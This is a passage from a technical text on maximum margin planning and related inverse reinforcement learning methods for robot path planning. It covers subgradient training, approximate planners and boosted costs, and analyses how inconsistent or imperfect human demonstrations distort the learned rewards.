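Maximum margin planning avoids the ambiguity in a different way. Its objective has exactly one minimum for any $\lambda$ above zero, and the planner then returns a single path, apart from ties. But the result depends on $\lambda$, the units and the loss field, all of which the designer chose, and the table above shows how much $\lambda$ alone can change it. If a driver on the small map took the road on seven trips out of ten and the shortcut on the other three, the method with a small $\lambda$ would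 give the road a higher reward and send the robot along it every time. This is probably what we want from a robot, but it misrepresents how often the driver took the shortcut.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is about the demonstrator's own reward, while maximum margin planning bounds a loss that the designer defined. That loss measures how far the robot strays from the demonstrated path, but not how much the demonstrator would mind the deviation.

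*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents maximum margin planning as a generalisation of apprenticeship learning. It argues in the method's favour that, with a suboptimal demonstrator, Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program may return only the trivial solution, with zero weights and a zero margin, whereas slack allows a nontrivial one. But a zero margin also indicates that Abbeel and Ng's procedure has succeeded, so the objection applies only to someone who wants to use the weights rather than just obtain a policy for the same MDP. Even with slack, the weights will not be right if no cost function fits the demonstration.

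The weights matter most for a robot that has to drive on new ground, and Ratliff and colleagues have the stronger case here. One could run Abbeel and Ng's procedure on several maps at once by treating them as a single MDP in which the first random event picks the map. The procedure would then return a mixture of policies for those maps. To act on a new map, the robot would have to replan under each round's weights and mix the resulting policies in the old proportions. Abbeel and Ng's theorems don't guarantee that this mixture would match what the demonstrator would have done there.

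## Training with subgradients, approximate planners and sampled estimates

Ratliff and colleagues minimise the hinge form of the maximum margin planning objective by running the planner repeatedly and correcting the weights after each run. The planner finds the path with the highest total reward on the loss-augmented map. The learner then lowers the reward for features on that path and raises it for features on the demonstrated path. Cells on both paths cancel out, so if the planner returns the demonstrated path, only the penalty on large weights changes the weights.

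Let $F_i$ be the table of features for map $i$, so that $F_ix$ totals each feature along a path $x$, and let $x_i^*$ be the planner's path. Each round computes

$$u=\frac1N\sum_i F_i(x_i-x_i^*)+\lambda w,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\alpha u,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the new weights break a constraint, such as a floor on costs, the learner moves them back to weights that satisfy it. The vector $u$ is a subgradient, which means that a flat surface with slope $u$, touching the objective at the current weights, never rises above it anywhere else. Where the objective is smooth, the ordinary gradient is the only subgradient. Where two paths tie on the loss-augmented map, the objective has a kink and either path gives a valid subgradient.

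### The update on the small map

In the map example, the demonstrator uses four cells of road although a shortcut crosses two cells of grass, each with a loss of 1. Both costs start at 1, the step size is 0.1 and there is no penalty on the weights. The demonstrated path has feature totals $(4,0)$ and the shortcut has $(0,2)$, so each time the planner takes the shortcut, $u$ is $(4,-2)$. The update then lowers the road's cost $r$ by 0.4 and raises the grass's cost $g$ by 0.2.

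| Updates so far | $r$ | $g$ | Road route | Shortcut | Shortcut minus its loss | Hinge bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

After two updates, the shortcut costs 2 more than the road route, which is the required margin. Without the loss field, training could have stopped after one update, when the two routes cost the same and the robot might take either.

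With no penalty on the size of the weights, the learner stops at the first weights that satisfy the margin, so the final weights depend on the starting weights. A different start could produce a different ratio between the grass and road weights.

### Step sizes and the rising objective

The penalty makes the solution unique but harder to reach. With $\lambda=1$ and a floor of 0.1 on each cost, the minimum is at $r=0.1$, $g=1.2$. If training continues from $(0.2,1.4)$ with the penalty added and the same step size, and the planner breaks the tie in favour of the road, the objective goes from 1.00 to 1.01, 0.895, 0.726 and then back up to 0.828. Ratliff and colleagues note that the objective often rises between steps, because the learner fixes the step sizes in advance and a step can carry the weights across a kink. They therefore avoid calling the method subgradient "descent".

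A line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps the best, can get stuck short of the minimum, as Ratliff and colleagues warned in 2007. This happens on the small map at $(0.2,1.4)$, where any step against either subgradient raises the objective. A line search would stop there with an objective of 1.00, although the minimum is 0.725. To get lower, the weights have to move along the kink so that both costs fall together, but a step against either subgradient goes in a different direction.

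With a constant step size, the road's cost settles at its floor, but the grass's cost keeps moving between 1.08 and 1.28. The penalty shrinks it by a tenth whenever it is above 1.2, and once it falls below 1.2, the planner takes the shortcut and the next update raises it. A step size of 0.01 narrows this range to 1.188 to 1.208, but the weights take about ten times as many rounds to reach it.

The 2006 paper's convergence theorem describes this trade-off in general. If no subgradient near the minimum $w^*$ is longer than $C$, and $\alpha$ is at most $1/\lambda$, then after $t$ rounds

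$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2\ \le\ (1-\alpha\lambda)^t\,\|w_0-w^*\|^2+\frac{\alpha C^2}{\lambda}.$$

The first term shrinks by a constant factor each round, but the second does not shrink. On the small map, $\alpha\lambda=0.1$, so the first term falls tenfold in 22 rounds. The second term allows a final error of about 1.3, roughly ten times the largest error that actually remains. The guarantee is much weaker when the penalty is small. With $\lambda=0.01$ and the same step size, the first term takes about 2,300 rounds to fall tenfold, and the second term is a hundred times larger.

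A step size that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ brings the weights to the minimum, but progress is slower than with a constant step. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues often use $\alpha_t=\rho/(t+m)$, where $\rho$ sets the overall scale and a larger $m$ makes the early steps shrink more gradually. The last weights may not be the best, so the 2007 version of the algorithm returns the weights with the lowest objective value seen during the run.

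The learner can also update after each example rather than after a full pass over all of them. This takes less computation, but the weights keep shifting even near the best compromise because each example changes them in a different direction. Ratliff and colleagues used this version in 2007 to read handwritten words, with 600 training examples and 5,500 test examples in each of ten runs. The ten runs took 17 seconds in total. The error of 0.20 was statistically the same as a slower solver's published result, and it fell to 0.13 when they trained on 5,500 examples and tested on 600.

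They also compared the method with a commercial quadratic programming solver on the task of labelling laser points as shrubbery, trees or buildings. Memory limited the solver to about 30,000 of the 20 million points. On that subset, the subgradient method reached a lower objective value than the solver's best after 1,950 rounds, which took about as long as the solver's 65 minutes. A variant that rescales each step using past subgradients took about 15 minutes. However, the lower objective is not conclusive, because these runs used an approximate labelling algorithm that can understate how far the weights violate the margin. The memory saving is more certain, because the subgradient method's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of training points.

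Units affect training as well as the final answer, so Neu and Szepesvári's complaint about feature scales applies here too. Suppose the designer counts grass in half-cells, so that each grass cell has a feature value of 2, and starts from the same costs per cell. The same step size now raises the cost of a grass cell by 0.8 per update instead of 0.2, because doubling the feature doubles both the change in its weight and the effect of that weight on the cost. After two updates, grass costs 13 times as much as road, compared with 7 times in the original units.

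### Learning while driving

The method also works for a robot that learns on the job. The robot sees a map, plans a path with its current weights, then sees the path it should have taken and makes one update. On the $i$-th map the step size is $1/(\lambda i)$. Ratliff and colleagues assumed in 2006 that some fixed weights $w^*$ satisfy the margin requirement on every map with no slack. They then bounded the total loss of the robot's paths over $n$ maps by

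$$\frac{1+\ln n}{\lambda}+n\lambda\|w^*\|^2.$$

If the designer chooses $\lambda$ to balance the two terms, this becomes $2\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$. (The 2006 and 2007 papers both omit the factor of 2.) The total grows more slowly than $n$, so the average loss per map tends to zero. The designer must know the number of maps and the length of $w^*$ in advance to choose this $\lambda$.

The theorem assumes only that the feature vector of each state has length at most 1, which does not seem to be enough. An update adds up features over whole paths, and on the small map it has length $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. If all weights start at zero, every route scores zero and the planner may choose the shortcut, for a loss of 2. Yet the weights $(-0.4,0.2)$ satisfy the margin, and with the recommended $\lambda$ the formula allows a loss of only 0.9 on the first map. The argument requires a limit on the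 feature totals along a path. Longer paths then require smaller features, which need larger weights to achieve the same margin. The bound therefore depends on path length, although Ratliff and colleagues are right that it does not depend on the number of states.

The 2007 bound does not require perfect weights to exist. It has an extra term, the sum of the hinge brackets for $w^*$ over all the maps. If no weights fit the demonstrations, this term grows in proportion to the number of maps, and the average loss need not approach zero. The term can also be large when planning with $w^*$ would produce perfect driving, because a bracket can be much larger than the loss it bounds.

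### When the planner misses a path

The analysis so far assumes that the planner finds the lowest-cost path. Suppose that on the small map, with both costs at 1, the planner fails to find the shortcut and returns the road route. This matches the demonstrated path, so the update is zero apart from the penalty. The learner computes a bracket of 0 when the true value is 4, and training appears to have succeeded. But the costs are still wrong, and a better planner, or the same planner on a map where the shortcut is easier to find, will send the robot across the grass.

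Small planning errors can have large effects because the bracket is a difference between two totals. Suppose the demonstrated path has a cost of 1,000 and the lowest-cost loss-augmented alternative has a cost of 990. A planner guaranteed to come within 1% of the optimum may return a path with a cost of 999.9, which makes the measured violation 0.1 instead of 10.

Two results in the 2007 paper address such errors. The first shows that if a solver always finds a solution worth at least a fraction $\eta$ of the best, its answer gives a subgradient that is wrong by at most $1-\eta$ times the best solution's score. The second shows that if each subgradient is wrong by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the objective, the bound on the long-run average loss grows by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an error of 10% would raise the bound by about 11%. Ratliff and colleagues concede that approximate solvers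 do not produce the kind of subgradient this second result requires, probably because, as in the 1,000-against-990 example, an error that is small compared with the cost of a path can be as large as the whole bracket.

Abbeel and Ng's procedure fails more visibly. In the three-policy example, it starts from C and needs both A and B to match the demonstrator. Suppose the planner can never find B. In the second round the weights are $(0,1)$, A and C both score zero, and the margin stays at 0.4 however long the loop runs. The stopping test never passes, so the user at least knows that the learner has not matched the demonstrator, but cannot tell whether the planner is weak or the demonstration is unachievable.

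If the planner's error has a known limit, its effect is easy to bound. Let $e$ be the arrow from the running point to the demonstrator, and suppose that, under weights of length 1, the planner's policy always scores within $\eta$ of the best. The new policy then lies at least $\|e\|-\eta$ from the running point in the direction of the demonstrator, compared with at least $\|e\|$ for an exact planner. The distance $\|e\|$ keeps falling as long as it is greater than $\eta$. While it is at least $2\eta$, each round makes at least a quarter of the progress guaranteed with an exact planner, so the bound on the number of rounds grows at most fourfold. An approximate planner therefore causes no special difficulty if its error is well below the accuracy the user wants. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have no useful error bound, so the stall at 0.4 cannot be ruled out for them.

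### Sampled feature expectations

Simulated runs give only estimates of a policy's feature expectations. As Abbeel and Ng's learner approaches the demonstrator, the difference between their feature expectations, which sets the weights, shrinks, but the sampling error does not. In the third round of the projection version, the weights are $(0.176,0.106)$ and the planner should return A. If sampling puts the running point 0.05 too high on the first feature and 0.05 too low on the second, the weights become $(0.126,0.156)$ and the planner returns B. The round is wasted because the previous one had already moved the running point as close to the demonstrator as it can get along the line towards B.

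The error also affects the stopping test. If every listed policy's estimate is within $\tau$ of its true feature expectations, the same holds for any mixture of them. The learner's true distance from the estimated demonstrator is then at most $t+\tau$. The user can make $\tau$ small by simulating more runs. But the final quadratic program picks the mixture with the smallest estimated distance, so it tends to favour policies whose sampling errors make them seem closer than they are. Fresh simulated runs of the chosen mixture would give a fairer estimate of the distance.

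### Learning with the same approximate solver

A planner's errors can matter even if the robot uses the same planner after training, because training does not always adapt the weights to them. *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, by Kulesza and Pereira, gives two examples. They involve assigning labels to connected nodes instead of planning paths, but the learner has the same task of finding weights under which a solver returns the demonstrated answer.

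In one counterexample, three nodes form a triangle. One node can take label A or B, another B or C, and the last C or A, so only one pair of neighbours can agree at a time. Each pair has a score for agreeing, and the correct labelling makes the highest-scoring pair agree. The data contain three cases, with scores $(4,3,3)$, $(3,4,3)$ and $(3,3,4)$. An exact solver with equal weights labels all three cases correctly.

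The approximate solver relaxes the problem to a linear program, which lets a node take half of one label and half of another. It can then collect half the score of each of the three pairs. With scores $(4,3,3)$ that is 5, which beats the correct answer's 4, so the solver returns this half-and-half answer. No weights make the solver return the correct answer in all three cases. To rank the right pair highest in each case, every weight must be more than three quarters of each other weight. But then the half-and-half answer scores more than 4.25 times the weight of the correct pair, while the correct answer scores only 4 times that weight. Learning fails here even though the solver's score is never more than 1.5 times the true best, which is a respectable guarantee for an approximation.

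The other counterexample is in a sense worse, because good weights exist but the learner moves away from them. Kulesza and Pereira use loopy belief propagation, a solver in which neighbouring nodes exchange messages until their labels settle. On a four-node network, the correct labels depend on the sign of $\alpha+\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are scores for two types of node. The approximate solver in effect uses the sign of $\alpha+1.089\beta$. They train with the perceptron rule, which is the maximum margin planning update without a loss field or a penalty on the weights. With the approximate solver, the weights $(1,-1)$ label both training examples correctly. But each pass through the data changes the weights by $(-0.05,0.05)$, which is the opposite direction, and the training never ends. The updates lead towards weights that would be right for an exact solver.

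These examples are artificial, and Kulesza and Pereira also prove positive results for linear programming relaxations. If some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct answer at least $m$ above every alternative, including fractional ones, and the feature totals of a correct answer and any alternative differ by at most $R$, the perceptron makes at most $R^2/m^2$ mistakes. In ordinary path planning, the linear program over visitation counts already has an optimal solution that is a single path or policy, so relaxing the problem loses no accuracy. Problems arise when the robot has too many joints or too large a map for exact planning.

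*A learning error analysis for structured prediction with approximate inference* (2017) is more optimistic. It finds that approximate solvers can do as well as exact ones, as measured by the learner's error, and reports good results on text classification, sequence labelling and sentence parsing. The two papers are compatible, since together they show that approximate solvers can succeed but can also fail. A good approximation ratio is therefore not enough to justify putting a planner inside the training loop. It seems more useful to check the learned paths on maps outside the training set, preferably with a better planner on a few small maps.

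Ratliff and colleagues treat the learned costs as specific to one planner, so the feature totals have to match how that planner adds up costs. The planner in their outdoor experiments averages costs over a window around the robot, so the totals must include every cell in that window. Its paths can also cross cells at any angle, so the totals must weight each cell by the distance travelled through it. If the planner instead used the highest cost in the window, the objective would no longer be convex.

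### Boosted and exponentiated costs

Better optimisation cannot help if no linear combination of the features explains the demonstration. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, let the learner build new features as it goes. Their algorithm, MMPBoost, repeats five steps:

1. Fit the weights on the current features by maximum margin planning.
2. Plan on the loss-augmented maps.
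3. Label the cells on the planned paths +1 and the cells on the demonstrated paths −1.
4. Train a classifier or regression to predict these labels from the basic features.
5. Apply it to every cell of every map, and add its output to the list of features.

The new feature is high where the planner wrongly goes and low where the demonstrator goes, so a positive weight on it corrects both errors. This is a form of boosting, which builds an accurate predictor by adding up many simple ones.

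They tested MMPBoost on a greyscale overhead image and five blurred copies of it. On held-out ground, the linear method again did little better than a straight line, while MMPBoost followed the demonstrator much more closely. The first feature it added was largely a road detector. MMPBoost also beat a version of the linear method with extra features designed by hand for this kind of image.

Another test used several kilometres of driving by an experienced operator, which Ratliff and colleagues cut into 301 examples, each covering the ground within 10 metres of the robot. After a few rounds, the learned costs had a clearly lower average loss than costs that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. The researchers did not know what path the operator intended at each moment, which weakens the comparison. They assumed it was the next 10 metres he drove, although he could see things that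 the robot's sensors could not and kept getting new information along the way. The reported loss is also an average over the same 301 examples, so it does not show how well the costs would work on new ground.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes a rival method, objects that MMPBoost's classifiers look only at the demonstrated path and the current best path. A feature that separates these two paths may have unwanted effects elsewhere on the map. Later rounds can correct these effects, but only if they lead the planner to choose a wrong path.

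MMPBoost still has to run the linear method inside each round to keep costs positive, which makes it slow and awkward to program. *Learning to Search* replaced MMPBoost with LEARCH, the exponentiated method from the previous section, which needs no floor on costs. Each round adds a regression's output to the logarithm of the cost. On the small map, the regression predicts −1 for road and +1 for grass. With a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies the road's cost by $e^{-0.1}$ and the grass's by $e^{0.1}$. Both costs start at 1, and after seven rounds the road's is 0.50 and the grass's is 2.01. The road route then has a total cost of 1.99, and the shortcut has a total cost of 4.03.

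If the regression is a linear least-squares fit, it also removes the problem with units. Counting grass in half-cells halves the fitted coefficient, but the prediction for each cell stays the same. However, the objective is no longer convex in the weights. Ratliff and colleagues prove that a small enough step lowers the objective if the learner can follow the functional gradient exactly, but in practice the regression only approximates it.

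In the greyscale comparison, LEARCH reached a substantially lower objective within 20 iterations than the linear method did in 300. On a site of about 60 square kilometres, its average loss on held-out paths was 0.551, compared with 0.675 for a hand-tuned cost map. A team member who had not worked directly on either map drew these test paths. More flexible regressions, such as neural networks and regression trees, often fitted the training paths more closely but did worse on new ones. The best overall choice was a linear function with a few simple trees added as features.

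Learning can also speed up the planner. Legged robots need a planner that chooses each foothold, and this planner is often too slow to rerun while the robot is moving. Ratliff and colleagues used MMPBoost to train a simple planner to reproduce the footstep planner's body paths, then used the simple planner's costs to guide the footstep planner's search. The margin method was imperfect for this purpose because a search guide needs to estimate the actual cost of reaching the goal, and multiplying all costs by ten changes that estimate without changing the best path. In 2007 they got more accurate estimates by fitting the costs of the example paths directly.

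### Margins on single actions

A margin over actions instead of paths removes the planner from training altogether. Give each action $a$ in state $s$ a score $q(s,a)$, and require the demonstrator's action to beat every other action by a margin. For $N$ recorded states with demonstrated actions $a_i$, the objective is

$$J(q)=\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\max_a\big(q(s_i,a)+l(s_i,a)\big)-q(s_i,a_i)\Big],$$

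where $l$ is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 1 for any other. This is the hinge bracket from before with rewards instead of costs, but the learner now finds the maximum by comparing a handful of actions.

*Learning to Search* applies a margin of this kind to a four-legged robot. The learner compares 961 positions for the next footstep and learns a cost function that gives the demonstrated position the lowest cost. It plans only one step ahead, which works when the features describe most of what matters about a foothold. On tasks where an action's consequences appear much later, the method has the same weakness as behavioural cloning, because nothing in the objective depends on where an action leads.

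Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, add that information with a penalty. If $q$ is the value of acting optimally under some reward, then the reward for a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$ is approximately

$$\hat R=q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

For example, if an action scores 10 and the best score in the next state is also 10, a discount factor of 0.9 implies a reward of 1. The algorithm, RCAL, adds a penalty to $J(q)$ equal to a coefficient times the average absolute value of $\hat R$. This favours scores that imply a reward of zero almost everywhere. The penalty depends only on where actions lead, so anyone's recorded moves can contribute to it, even those of a driver who acts at random. RCAL fits $q$ by boosting classification trees, so the designer doesn't have to choose features.

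In a highway simulator, Piot and colleagues compared RCAL with a version without its penalty, and with two methods that infer a reward and then solve for a policy from the recorded data. Each learner had five demonstrated trajectories of up to several hundred steps. With no other data, RCAL did best, and the solver failed to converge when using the rewards the two methods inferred. With 100 short random trajectories added, RCAL performed about as well as the better of the two reward-inferring methods, and far better than the version without the penalty. RCAL used 30 trees, while that reward-inferring method used 3,645 hand-specified features.

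They repeated the comparison on 100 randomly generated MDPs, with 100 sets of demonstrations for each, and RCAL again did best. These tests suited RCAL because the demonstrator was always optimal and the true reward was zero in most states, as RCAL's penalty assumes. The reward-learning methods also had to use a solver that often failed on the larger problems, so their poor results are weak evidence about the rewards they had inferred. RCAL's penalty is not convex, so boosting may stop at a local minimum.

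Dropping the planner also affects how well the learned function transfers to a new map. A cost per cell still applies when the roads are rearranged, because the planner can compute a new route. The score $q(s,a)$ already includes an action's consequences in the MDP that produced the data, so if a road closes, the score can be wrong even when the demonstrator's reward has not changed. RCAL's implied reward $\hat R$ might transfer better, but Piot and colleagues use it only as a penalty during training and evaluate the policy in the same MDP that supplied the demonstrations.

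## What imperfect demonstrations do to the learned reward

People demonstrate imperfectly in at least three ways. A driver may choose inconsistently, taking different routes on different days. He may take an unachievable path, one that is not optimal under any cost function in the learner's class, such as a needless detour over uniform grass. Or he may make the same mistake every time.

*Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes training an off-road vehicle with LEARCH, the exponentiated form of maximum margin planning. The demonstrations contained inconsistent choices, unachievable paths and occasional outright errors. The researchers did not want experts to clean up the recordings, because this takes time and people may be no better at spotting small errors than at avoiding them. Discarding every flawed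 demonstration would have removed much of their data.

### A driver who varies between two routes

Suppose a driver takes route A on 60% of trips and route B on the other 40%, and each route has a loss of 1 when he demonstrated the other. The trips can be in different places. Maps share features, so the learner cannot distinguish two forks whose features match.

Let $d$ be how much more B costs than A. When the driver took A, the hinge bracket is $\max(0,1-d)$, and when he took B it is $\max(0,1+d)$. The average is

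$$0.6\max(0,1-d)+0.4\max(0,1+d).$$

Between $d=-1$ and $d=1$ this equals $1-0.2d$, which falls as $d$ rises. Above 1 it equals $0.4(1+d)$, which rises. The minimum is therefore at $d=1$, and the planner always takes A.

The minimum is also at $d=1$ for a 51/49 or a 99/1 split, so the cost gap shows which route the driver took more often, but not how much more often. A large enough penalty on the weights makes the gap depend on the split. With one feature per route, the gap for the 60/40 driver becomes $0.4/\lambda$ once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4, but it then also depends on the designer's choice of $\lambda$.

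Always taking A is sensible if the driver took B by mistake, but it is a poor choice if the driver took B whenever A was muddy and the robot's features don't include mud. Abbeel and Ng's mixture would reproduce the 60/40 split even if the trips along B were mistakes. A probability model can also fit the split directly.

With two routes, more data helps. In ten recorded trips, this driver has a 17% chance of taking B more often than A and a 20% chance of taking each five times. In a hundred trips, the chance of taking B more often falls to about 2%.

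### Three routes and no majority

Now add a route C and let the driver take the three routes on 40%, 30% and 30% of trips, with a loss of 1 between any two. If all three cost the same, every bracket is 1, and so is the average. Making A cheaper by $d$, with $d$ at most 1, changes the average to

$$0.4(1-d)+0.6(1+d)=1+0.2d.$$

This is worse. The 40% of trips along A gain $d$ each, but the other 60% lose $d$ each.

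No other set of costs does better. Each bracket is at least 1 plus the demonstrated route's cost minus the cheaper of the other two, and the cheaper of two costs is never more than any weighted average of them. Therefore

- the bracket for A is at least $1+c_A-\tfrac12(c_B+c_C)$,
- the bracket for B is at least $1+c_B-\tfrac13(2c_A+c_C)$,
- the bracket for C is at least $1+c_C-\tfrac13(2c_A+c_B)$.

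Adding these with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 cancels all the costs and leaves 1. Equal costs reach this bound, and checking the cases of equality shows that no other costs do.

Even with a million recorded trips, the learner would score the three routes equally, and the planner would have to break the tie arbitrarily, even though a robot that always takes A has an average loss of 0.6, compared with 0.7 for B or C. A's cost advantage appears abruptly when its share of the trips passes one half. Shares of 51/25/24 give A the full advantage of 1, while shares of 49/26/25 give it none.

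### Which losses avoid the problem

Statisticians call a training objective consistent if minimising it with unlimited data, and with no restriction on the scores, also minimises the loss the designer cares about. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) studied this for the hinge objective in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*. They credit Liu (2007) with showing that, for a loss of 0 or 1, the objective is consistent only if some answer always has a probability of at least one half. They extend the converse, that this condition guarantees consistency, to every loss that is a distance, meaning that it is symmetric and that the loss between two answers is never more than the sum of their losses to a third.

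Without a majority, most losses fail. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that with more than two possible answers, consistency requires that for any three answers $y_1,y_2,y_3$ there is an answer $z$ lying between each pair:

$$L(y_1,y_2)=L(y_1,z)+L(z,y_2),$$

and likewise for the other two pairs. The answer $z$ may be one of the three. Routes A, B and C fail this test because every pair is 1 apart. On a grid map, so do three routes of equal length that separate at the start and meet again only at the goal, if the loss counts the cells off the demonstrated path. A path between all three pairs would have to avoid every cell that only one of them uses, and there would be nothing left to drive on.

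The objective is consistent when the loss is a distance measured along a tree, the simplest case being a line. Suppose three parallel tracks cross a field, with a loss of 1 between neighbours and 2 between the outer two, and the driver takes the left track on 40% of trips and the others on 30% each. The average loss is 0.9 for the left track, 0.7 for the middle and 1.1 for the right. The average hinge loss is 1.7 if all three tracks cost the same and 1.4 if the middle costs 1 less than the others, so the learner picks the middle track. This is the right choice for that loss because the middle track has the lowest average loss, although the driver took the left track most often.

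The smoothed loss field from the 2006 experiments also measures distance, but it levels off at 1, so tracks that are far enough apart have nearly equal losses again and the condition fails.

Even with only two routes, the hinge objective can favour the one with the higher average loss if the routes differ in length, because counting cells is then not symmetric. On the earlier road-and-grass map, the shortcut has a loss of 2 when the driver took the road, but the road has a loss of 4 when he took the shortcut. Suppose he takes the road on 60% of trips. Always taking the road then has an average loss of $0.4\times4=1.6$, while always taking the shortcut has an average loss of $0.6\times2=1.2$. The shortcut is better by the designer's loss, but the hinge objective still gives the road the higher reward, because its slope depends only on how often the driver took each route. The designer may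 well have wanted to follow the majority, but in that case the loss field expressed that goal poorly.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues also propose a corrected objective. The ordinary bracket takes its maximum over single alternatives. Theirs takes it over random mixtures of answers, considering only mixtures for which the demonstrated answer would be the best single guess. With shares of 40/30/30, the corrected objective averages 0.667 when the routes cost the same and 0.6 when A costs 1 less, so minimizing it selects A. Another version, the max-min-margin loss, is consistent for every loss but no longer reduces to a support vector machine when there are two answers. Both are harder to compute than the original. A planner that finds lowest-cost paths can't search over mixtures by itself, so the corrections lose much of what made maximum margin planning practical.

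Even a consistent method could still fail on a robot, because the theory assumes the learner can set every route's cost separately. A robot has one cost function for all its maps and may lack the features to distinguish A from B.

### Paths that no cost makes optimal

On the road-and-grass map, a road cell has a fixed cost of 1 and a grass cell has cost $g$. The driver takes four cells of road rather than two of grass, so the bracket is $4-(2g-2)=6-2g$ until $g$ reaches 3 and zero after that, which means this demonstration pushes $g$ up.

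In a second demonstration, the map is all grass. The driver wanders over 12 cells although a direct path takes 10, and 5 of the direct path's cells are off his route. His route costs more than the direct path whatever the cost of grass. The bracket is $12g-(10g-5)=2g+5$, which pulls $g$ down exactly as strongly as the first demonstration pulls it up.

| Grass cost $g$ | Bracket, road map | Bracket, grass map | Average bracket | Average loss of planner's paths |
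|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The average bracket is constant up to $g=3$, so any penalty on the weights, however small, pushes $g$ to its lowest allowed value. The robot then crosses the grass on the first map, contradicting the only demonstration that was relevant to the choice between road and grass. On the wandering driver's map, the robot takes the same direct path at every value of $g$.

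The effect of such a demonstration on the learned reward grows with its excess length. A path ten cells too long would cancel five demonstrations like the road one. Ratliff and colleagues say people often draw paths a few percent longer than necessary. On a route of a thousand cells, 3% is 30 cells, enough to cancel fifteen demonstrations like the road one. The per-example factor in the 2006 objective can weaken this effect but not remove it.

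Unachievable paths have many causes. A driver may stay farther from an obstacle than the planner's safety margin requires, or pass it on the left when the right was slightly shorter. The robot's features may not include what the driver was avoiding. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) consider this a serious drawback of maximum margin planning, and one that arises quite often because people behave imperfectly and planners model only part of what matters.

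The table also suggests a different response. The loss of the planner's own paths drops from 3.5 to 2.5 once $g$ passes 2, so it does distinguish good values of $g$ from bad ones. Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control*, minimise this loss directly instead of the hinge bound. They treat the planner as a black box and use a search method that tries many sets of weights and moves towards the better ones. This would pick route A in the 40/30/30 example. But the loss jumps whenever the planner changes route and is flat in between, so the search loses the guarantee that comes with a convex objective. It also has to run the planner for every set of weights it tries.

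Doerr and colleagues developed this method for a humanoid robot with 11 joints in each arm and hand, for which good demonstrations are hard to get. Moving a robot arm by hand produces jerky motions, and sometimes the demonstrator can usefully show only the final grasp. A loss can score just the demonstrated part, whereas earlier methods needed a complete path.

### Normalising the counts

LEARCH keeps the margin but changes the update, which normally raises the cost of ground that the planned paths visit more often than the demonstrated paths do. In the two-map example with low-cost grass, the planned paths visit grass $2+10=12$ times. The demonstrated paths also visit grass 12 times and the road 4 times. The difference for grass is zero, so its cost never rises.

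The remedy is to divide each set of counts by its total before comparing them. Grass then makes up all of the planned visits but only three quarters of the demonstrated ones, so its cost $g$ goes up. Once $g$ passes 3, the planner takes the road even on the loss-augmented map. Grass then makes up 71% of the planned visits and 75% of the demonstrated ones, so each update lowers $g$ only slightly. With small steps, $g$ stays near 3 instead of falling to its minimum, and the robot takes the road.

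Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, proposed dividing the counts by their total. Ratliff and colleagues divide by the length of the count vector and report similar results either way. They show that if every cell looks the same, a path's excess length has no effect after normalisation. They also prove that the normalised direction partly agrees with the original unless the two sets of counts are proportional.

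With normalised counts, the learner no longer follows the gradient of the margin objective, so the earlier bounds on convergence and on the robot's loss don't apply. It also learns nothing from a demonstration that is twice as long as the planned path but crosses the same mix of ground. This is desirable if the driver was careless, but if he made the detour to avoid something the features only partly capture, normalising discards the evidence in the extra length.

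Silver and colleagues tested the ordinary update on a map with two demonstrated paths, one that wandered over grass and one that avoided it. The update set the cost of grass too low for the robot to reproduce the second path. With normalised counts, the cost was about 12% higher and the robot reproduced that path.

### A corridor around the example

The other remedy deals with small errors. Nobody draws the exact cheapest path, so LEARCH can treat the demonstration as a corridor that contains it. The learner no longer requires the drawn path to beat every alternative. It requires this only of the cheapest path within the corridor, and the bracket becomes

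$$\min_{x\,\in\,\text{corridor}} c\cdot x\ -\ \min_x\,(c-l)\cdot x.$$

If the corridor around the wandering path is wide enough to include the direct path, the first term is $10g$ instead of $12g$. The bracket is then 5 for every $g$, so it no longer pulls $g$ down.

In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, two demonstrated paths passed slightly too close to some trees, so the learned cost of trees stayed too low for the robot to reproduce one of the paths. When corridors let the learner smooth both paths, the learned cost of trees was three times as high on average.

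The corridor can make the objective non-convex. Suppose the corridor on the road map is wide enough to include the grass shortcut. The bracket becomes $\min(4,2g)-\min(4,2g-2)$, which is 2 for every $g$ below 2, then falls to 0 at $g=3$. The objective is flat at $g=1$, so a learner that starts there has no gradient to raise the cost of grass. In effect, because grass has a low cost at that point, the shortcut replaces the road as the demonstration, and the learner makes no correction.

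Silver and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct bad cases like this, but they found that using several examples prevented them in practice. This seems plausible, since another demonstration with a narrower corridor could still raise the cost of grass, but they observed it only on their own maps, and it isn't guaranteed on others. The corridor width also has to be chosen carefully. On held-out paths, small corridors worked better than none, but large ones lost the benefit because they smoothed away what the driver had meant to show.

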